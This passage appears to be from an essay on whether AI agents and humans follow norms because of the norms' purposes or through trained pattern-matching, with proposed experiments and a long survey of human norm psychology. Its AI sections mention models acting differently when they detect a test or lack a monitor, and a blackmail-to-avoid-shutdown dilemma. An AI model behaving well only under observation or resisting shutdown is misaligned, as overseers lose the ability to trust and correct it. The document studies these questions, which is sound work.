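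| It could shut off 12 percent of a practice network with no customers | Goes ahead, since nobody can lose power | Probably asks for approval, since the case looks familiar |
| It could make five cuts of 9 percent each in quick succession | Asks for approval, since the cuts add up | May go ahead, unless it has seen similar cases |
| Nobody is monitoring it | Asks for approval as usual | Depends on whether the training covered unmonitored cases |
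| An operator tells it to stop every attack at once | Considers whether haste could cause an outage | Follows the instruction that most resembles its training |

Both readings predict that explanations help in new situations, so better performance on unfamiliar tests doesn't show which is right. Their predictions differ when a rule's purpose calls for something other than its usual application. An agent guided by the purpose should sometimes depart from the trained conduct, as on the practice network, and should also extend that conduct to cases that look quite different. An agent with broad training should do well on cases similar to its training data and become less reliable as cases grow less similar, whether or not the reason for the rule applies to them.

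Monitoring is irrelevant to the rule's purpose, because customers lose power whether or not anyone is watching. An agent that has taken on the reason for the rule should therefore behave the same in both cases. The second reading supports no such general prediction, because the training data may or may not have included text about acting well unobserved. Some models behave differently when they recognize a test, and *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that reward training can teach agents to respect safety rules only in some contexts. Good conduct without a monitor doesn't prove the first reading either, since the scolded driver always stops at red lights, even when nobody is watching.

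Testing a model with conflicting instructions is informative only if training has not already settled the conflict. The constitution generally ranks human oversight of AI above helpfulness, and a model could simply learn that ranking. A better test would set two instructions of equal standing against each other and vary their wording. If the model has taken on the reasons, its choice should depend on the likely consequences and stay the same when someone rephrases an instruction or moves it to the end of the prompt. If it relies on resemblance to earlier text, such changes could reverse its choice.

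An agent's written explanation of its choice is weaker evidence than the choice itself. After training on advice, a model facing the dilemma about Kyle went through five options and concluded that an AI willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down ought to be shut down. The argument is good, but the training had supplied many like it, and some researchers hold that giving reasons is itself a norm that people learn. Written reasoning is also less informative in newer models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

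A more direct experiment would teach the same conduct for different reasons. Two groups of models would train on identical cases in which an agent asks for approval. One group would learn that approval prevents accidental outages, and the other that it leaves a record for the regulator. Both groups would then act on the practice network, where nobody can lose power but the regulator still wants records. If the models had adopted the reasons they were taught, the first group should go ahead without asking and the second should ask for approval. If both groups did the same thing, the content of the explanations would not have affected what they did on the practice network.

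## Whether human norm-following is different in kind

Asking whether a language model acts on reasons or only on its training assumes that people act on more than their own training. Castelfranchi made this assumption when he rejected accounts of norms based on reward alone, but researchers disagree about it. Some think people inherit mental machinery for norms, while others think ordinary learning and upbringing are enough. A group led by Joel Leibo at Google DeepMind argues that people follow norms in much the same way that language models write.

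### Inherited machinery or ordinary learning

In 2006, Sripada and the philosopher Stephen Stich proposed that people inherit mechanisms specialized for norms. As Heyes (2024) describes their model in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, one mechanism detects behavior that suggests a norm and infers the rule behind it. A second stores the rule and motivates people to comply with it and to punish anyone who doesn't. The rules come from the surrounding society, and people follow them for their own sake, even when nobody would find out. Parsons attributed this kind of motive to socialization, whereas Sripada and Stich attribute it to an inborn mechanism.

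Heyes argues that the evidence they cite fits ordinary learning just as well:

| Evidence cited for inherited mechanisms | Another explanation |
|---|---|
| Every known society has norms | Societies with similar problems may have found similar solutions |
| Norms affect survival and reproduction | Important skills need not be innate, as reading shows |
| Three-year-olds protest when a puppet departs from what an adult did | Adults give children plenty of information to learn from |
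| People cooperate and punish even in anonymous, one-time games | They may be acting on habits learned where such behavior paid off |

Some findings also count against a mechanism devoted to rules. After hearing that a certain kind of music was common in a group, children aged 4 to 13 disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and gave reasons such as "that's not allowed". Adults in 30 European countries tended to rate questionable behavior, such as paying cash to avoid taxes, as more justifiable if they thought it was common. A mechanism for detecting rules should distinguish what is common from what is permitted. It might still fail to if such mistakes did little harm in the past, but Heyes points out that nobody has shown when they would have been useful.

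The evidence from punishment is also weaker than it once seemed. In laboratory games, people give up money to punish a stranger, even if the stranger will never know. Outside the laboratory, people in Western countries rarely make sacrifices to punish on behalf of others when nobody is watching. Participants in the games may be punishing partly to impress the experimenter. Heyes accepts that people sometimes punish for the sake of punishing, but notes that hamsters will also work for the chance to fight.

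Heyes proposes an alternative with two layers. The lower layer consists of processes that people share with many animals, such as learning from reward. A Victorian child who stood up whenever an adult entered the room may have started because it earned smiles. After many repetitions, the feeling of standing up in that setting becomes rewarding even without the smiles. The child would then be following the rule as an end in itself, without any inherited mechanism for norms.

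The upper layer is explicit thought about what people must, may or must not do. Heyes thinks children learn this way of thinking from other people, much as they learn to read. At about three, Chinese children begin to favor people they have seen helping others, while German children begin at about five. Among 10- to 15-year-olds, moral reasoning developed further when parents and friends asked for their opinions and checked that they had understood. These findings suggest that upbringing affects how such thinking develops, but an inherited capacity could also develop faster with practice.

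On this view, human norm-following differs in kind from that of other animals, but the difference is learned. The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that even the upper layer is a special kind of thinking. People may reason about norms in the same way they reason about causes. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, concedes that this may be right.

Experiments could test the two accounts against each other. Heyes suggests first rewarding children for doing the opposite of what an adult does, then showing them a puppet. If protest comes from familiarity and expected reward, the children should now object when the puppet copies the adult. If it comes from an inherited tendency to see rules, the rewards should make little difference. But children might take the rewards as evidence that the rule is to do the opposite, so objecting to the copying would not settle the question.

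### Tipping without thinking about the waiter

*Two Neurocomputational Building Blocks of Social Norm Compliance* (Colombo 2014) sketches how a brain could learn to comply with norms using only general-purpose calculations. If you eat several times at a restaurant abroad and don't know how much to tip, your brain could use Bayesian inference to work out from sights and sounds what kind of place it is and what the people there are likely to expect. It could then use reinforcement learning to choose a tip based on these estimates, with the waiter's cheerful or angry goodbye as the reward signal.

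At first you estimate how likely each action is to have a certain result, and after each outcome you correct a fraction of the error. If you think a 10 percent tip has a 50 percent chance of earning a cheerful goodbye, and you correct a fifth of the error, one cheerful goodbye raises the estimate to 60 percent.

Planning with a map takes effort. As the situation becomes familiar, the brain can instead rely on a single stored value for each action, like the scolded driver's estimates. You then tip without working out what the waiter expects. Colombo therefore predicts that complying with a norm can become a habit that doesn't involve thinking about other people's minds.

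This could explain why people tip in restaurants they will never return to, which is often given as an example of following norms for their own sake. The stored value comes from earlier meals and does not depend on whether there will be another. The prediction also conflicts with Bicchieri's view that people prefer to follow a social norm only if they have certain expectations of others. On her account, if you learn that nobody in the country you are in expects a tip, you no longer have a reason to leave one. If you are acting purely on a stored value, you will keep tipping until experience changes that value.

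Colombo presents this as a hypothesis about the brain. It plausibly explains how people learn to tip the right amount, but not how they recognize that amount as a norm. Someone could learn in the same way how large a bribe a customs officer wants, since the officer's expression also shows whether the sum was enough.

### Monkeys that changed their diet

The philosophers Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, think it is a mistake to look for a single mechanism. They start with normative regularities, and argue that many processes can sustain them. These are the socially maintained patterns on which Anagnou and Salge based their definition of machine norms. Someone who stands still on an escalator where others walk gets jostled, and may learn to walk without any idea of a rule. Most skiers stay on the marked runs because these lead to the lift and the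 parking lot, although the ski patrol may also scold those who leave them. By contrast, a tourist who looks up the tipping customs in a travel guide is following a rule stated in words.

On this approach, animals may have norms too, depending on how they react to one another. *Potent Social Learning and Conformity Shape a Wild Primate's Foraging Decisions* (van de Waal, Borgeaud and Whiten, 2013) describes one of the best-known cases, a study of wild vervet monkeys in South Africa. The study involved 109 monkeys in four groups, according to Scientific American's *Animal culture*. The researchers gave each group blue and pink corn and made one color taste bitter, so some groups learned to eat blue and others pink. Months later, the researchers offered both colors without the bitter taste.

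Live Science's *Everybody's Doing It* reports that infants who had never tasted the corn ate only the color their mothers ate. Ten young males then moved to groups with the opposite preference, and nine switched to the local color. Living Links' *I’ll have what she’s having* (2013) reports that the tenth, Lekker, immediately became the dominant male of his new group and kept to his old color.

The nine males may have trusted the residents. Groups averaged about 27 monkeys, so a newcomer that saw nearly all the residents avoid blue corn had good reason to suspect that it tasted bad there. They may instead have wanted the group's acceptance. Lekker's behavior fits the second explanation, because a dominant male has less to fear from disapproval, but Living Links notes that he may just have been set in his ways.

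None of these results shows that residents treated a newcomer differently for eating corn of the wrong color. Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, write that this kind of evidence is generally missing for animal traditions. Heyes would accept the switch as normative behavior if newcomers switched because residents rewarded the local choice or punished the other one. Researchers could also offer the corn to a newcomer in private, much as others gave language models a secret ballot. *Apes have culture but may not know that they do* (2015) describes comparing private and social choices as the standard test in humans, and reports that no known study had used it with other primates. A male that returned to his old color when alone would have been conforming because others were present.

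Other researchers doubt that any such evidence will be found. *The emergence of human prosociality* (2014) argues that individual learning and fear of retaliation are enough to explain primate behavior. In experiments it cites, chimpanzees punished thieves that took their own food, but dominant chimpanzees did not punish thieves that took food from other chimpanzees, even relatives. The vervets' readiness to switch may not be typical, since *Conformity and individual preference shape nest material use in zebra finches* (2026) notes that captive chimpanzees that moved between groups did not conform.

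Oddly, Mormon crickets meet the definition of a normative regularity, but the monkeys so far do not. The crickets qualify because, when hungry, they march in bands up to 10 kilometers long and eat those that fall out of step. Westra and Andrews accept this result because they want to identify the patterns first and then find out what produces each one.

Their definition does not settle whether the human processes are special. Andrews and colleagues distinguish five levels of rule-following, from patterns like the crickets' to rules that people state and discuss in a public language. They think only the last level is likely to be unique to humans. If they are right, the main difference between people and other animals is language, which is also what language models learn from people.

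### "What does a person such as I do?"

Leibo's group first set out its view in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), then developed it as a theory of human thought. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) treats each person as having something like a language model in the brain, which has absorbed the surrounding culture and produces actions by predicting how a pattern continues. On this view, people facing a choice in effect ask, though not necessarily in words, what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and "what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

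In the paper's example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden has a similar but probably stronger effect, and it comes to mind in many more situations. If there is a plate instead of a banana, Alice needs no reminder that plates are inedible, because her network already contains that knowledge.

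Leibo and colleagues use the same contrast to explain two kinds of norm. People can state an explicit norm, such as a law. A new one affects them only while they have it in mind, much as an instruction in a prompt affects a language model. An implicit norm, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, is one that nobody can state precisely. Repetition has built it into long-term memory, as fine-tuning builds a tendency into a model. Explicit norms can become implicit through practice.

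The theory fits the finding that most norm-following takes little effort. Deliberation is a long chain of predictions, which a second task such as memorizing digits can interrupt, while following an implicit norm takes only a step or two. Leibo and colleagues cite a study in which a mental load removed people's rationalizations but left their moral judgments intact.

In this theory, as in Castelfranchi's, sanctions work mainly as messages, so they can influence people who only hear of them. If a friend remarks that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister loses nothing, but you learn what people expect of prime ministers. The berry agents could not have learned from such a remark.

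Leibo and colleagues treat giving reasons as norm-following too. They describe weighing options and choosing the one with the best expected outcome as a procedure that some communities teach and enforce. For example, a journal may reject an economist's paper for departing from it. Other communities accept other justifications. Expert bow makers among the Hadza, who hunt most of their meat with bows, did not know some of the trade-offs in bow design and mostly defended their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". On this account, being rational means meeting the standards of justification in one's community, and those standards could have been different.

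Like people who soak their maize, the bow makers succeed without fully understanding their methods, but this doesn't show that when people do have reasons, those reasons are only a matter of custom. Leibo and colleagues also argue that their theory is simpler than theories based on reward, because it needs only one mechanism and no separate list of what people want. But the network the theory relies on has already absorbed a culture's desires, norms and arguments. They acknowledge that their approach explains less about how culture began. If the theory is flexible enough to reproduce everything its rivals explain, it must also predict something they don't.

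### Criticizing a norm that everyone follows

Suppose only sons inherit in some town, and everyone approves of this and scolds anyone who does otherwise. One daughter objects that the town condemns fathers who favor one son over another, and that the same reason applies to favoring sons over daughters. If people act by predicting what someone like them would do, it is not obvious how she could come up with this objection.

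Leibo and colleagues can answer that although the objection is new, the daughter has heard people argue from consistency before, and may see herself as someone who stands up to unfairness. They write that demands for reform often appeal to identity, and that a sense of what is appropriate need not be conservative. Changing the rules can also change what people think. US states legalized same-sex marriage at different times, and legalization itself shifted attitudes.

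This explains how the daughter came to object, but not whether she is right. If being rational means meeting the community's standards, the town could make her irrational by no longer accepting arguments from consistency, even though it would treat daughters no more fairly than before. The theory's defenders may reply that they are describing how people reason, and that a description need not settle who is right. That is reasonable, but then the theory cannot show that a good argument is just one that a community accepts.

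In one of the paper's own examples, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents. A community could approve of this answer, but it would still be wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Leibo and colleagues allow that some communities, such as scientists, correct their standards against the physical world. It is less clear what could correct a whole town's view of inheritance, apart from arguments like the daughter's.

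The other theories barely cover this case. Westra and Andrews regard ideals that a community does not yet follow as a matter for ethics, not for the science of social norms. In Heyes's account, people can renegotiate norms by talking about them, but general-purpose learning alone would give the daughter no reason to object to a practice that everyone around her rewards.

### Extending a norm to a new case

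A library forbids talking. Two visitors are chatting in sign language, and a third is silently watching a film on a screen so bright that nobody nearby can read. Someone who knew that the rule exists to let people read undisturbed would probably object to the film and ignore the conversation, while someone who judged only by how closely each activity resembles talking might do the opposite.

A person who works as a pattern completer can get this right too. Their chain of thought may include the step "the rule is there so that people can read", which makes them more likely to object to the film. But then the reason has affected what they do. On this reading, the theory describes how the brain acts on reasons and does not show that people never act on them.

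Leibo and colleagues give more weight to cases where people reach a conclusion first and find reasons for it afterwards. In one experiment, people saw figures on whether a gun ban had reduced crime. Those who were better with numbers could be less likely to accept a result that went against their politics, because they were more able to explain it away. Leibo and colleagues accept, however, that expertise normally improves decisions. Reasons evidently guide people in some cases and serve as excuses in others, as they do for Claude.

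The experiment proposed for AI agents, which teaches the same rule for different reasons, could help distinguish these cases in people. Those who learn that the library rule protects readers from distraction should object to the film, while those who learn that it keeps visitors from overhearing private conversations should object to the signing, at least if others can understand it. Most people would probably pass this test, which would be good evidence that they can act on a norm's purpose. It would not refute Leibo and colleagues, however, because their theory allows for such intermediate steps.

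### Obeying a norm alone

Obeying a norm in private is the easiest of the three for the theory to explain. The question "what does a person such as I do?" does not mention an audience, and an implicit norm remains in long-term memory when no one else is around. But the rival theories also explain it. Someone who waits for the walk signal on an empty street may have an inherited motive to comply, may find waiting rewarding in itself, may be acting on a stored value, or may simply think that the rule applies.

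The explanations differ more clearly if the person learns that the city has abolished the rule. Someone who waited only because the rule was in force can cross at once. Leibo and colleagues hold that implicit norms generally prevail when they conflict with explicit ones, and that "repetition changes implicit norms, not reflection". If waiting has become an implicit norm, the announcement alone should not stop the person from waiting. This is plausible for some norms, since people sometimes keep following a rule they know has been abolished.

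Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right is harder to reconcile with the theory. Swedish drivers had always kept left, yet they changed sides on the appointed day. Leibo and colleagues could reply that signs and other cars reminded drivers of the new rule, and that which side to drive on is an explicit norm. But they also hold that practice turns explicit norms into implicit ones, and few norms get more practice than this one. They would need to explain which well-practiced norms an announcement can override.

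A better test would have been to observe a driver alone on a country road at night in the first week, with no signs or other cars in view. Drifting back to the left would have shown that the old pattern still guided the driver. If the driver had stayed on the right, we would know they could act on the new rule without reminders. A driver who drifted left only when tired or distracted would have been relying on both the old pattern and the new rule.
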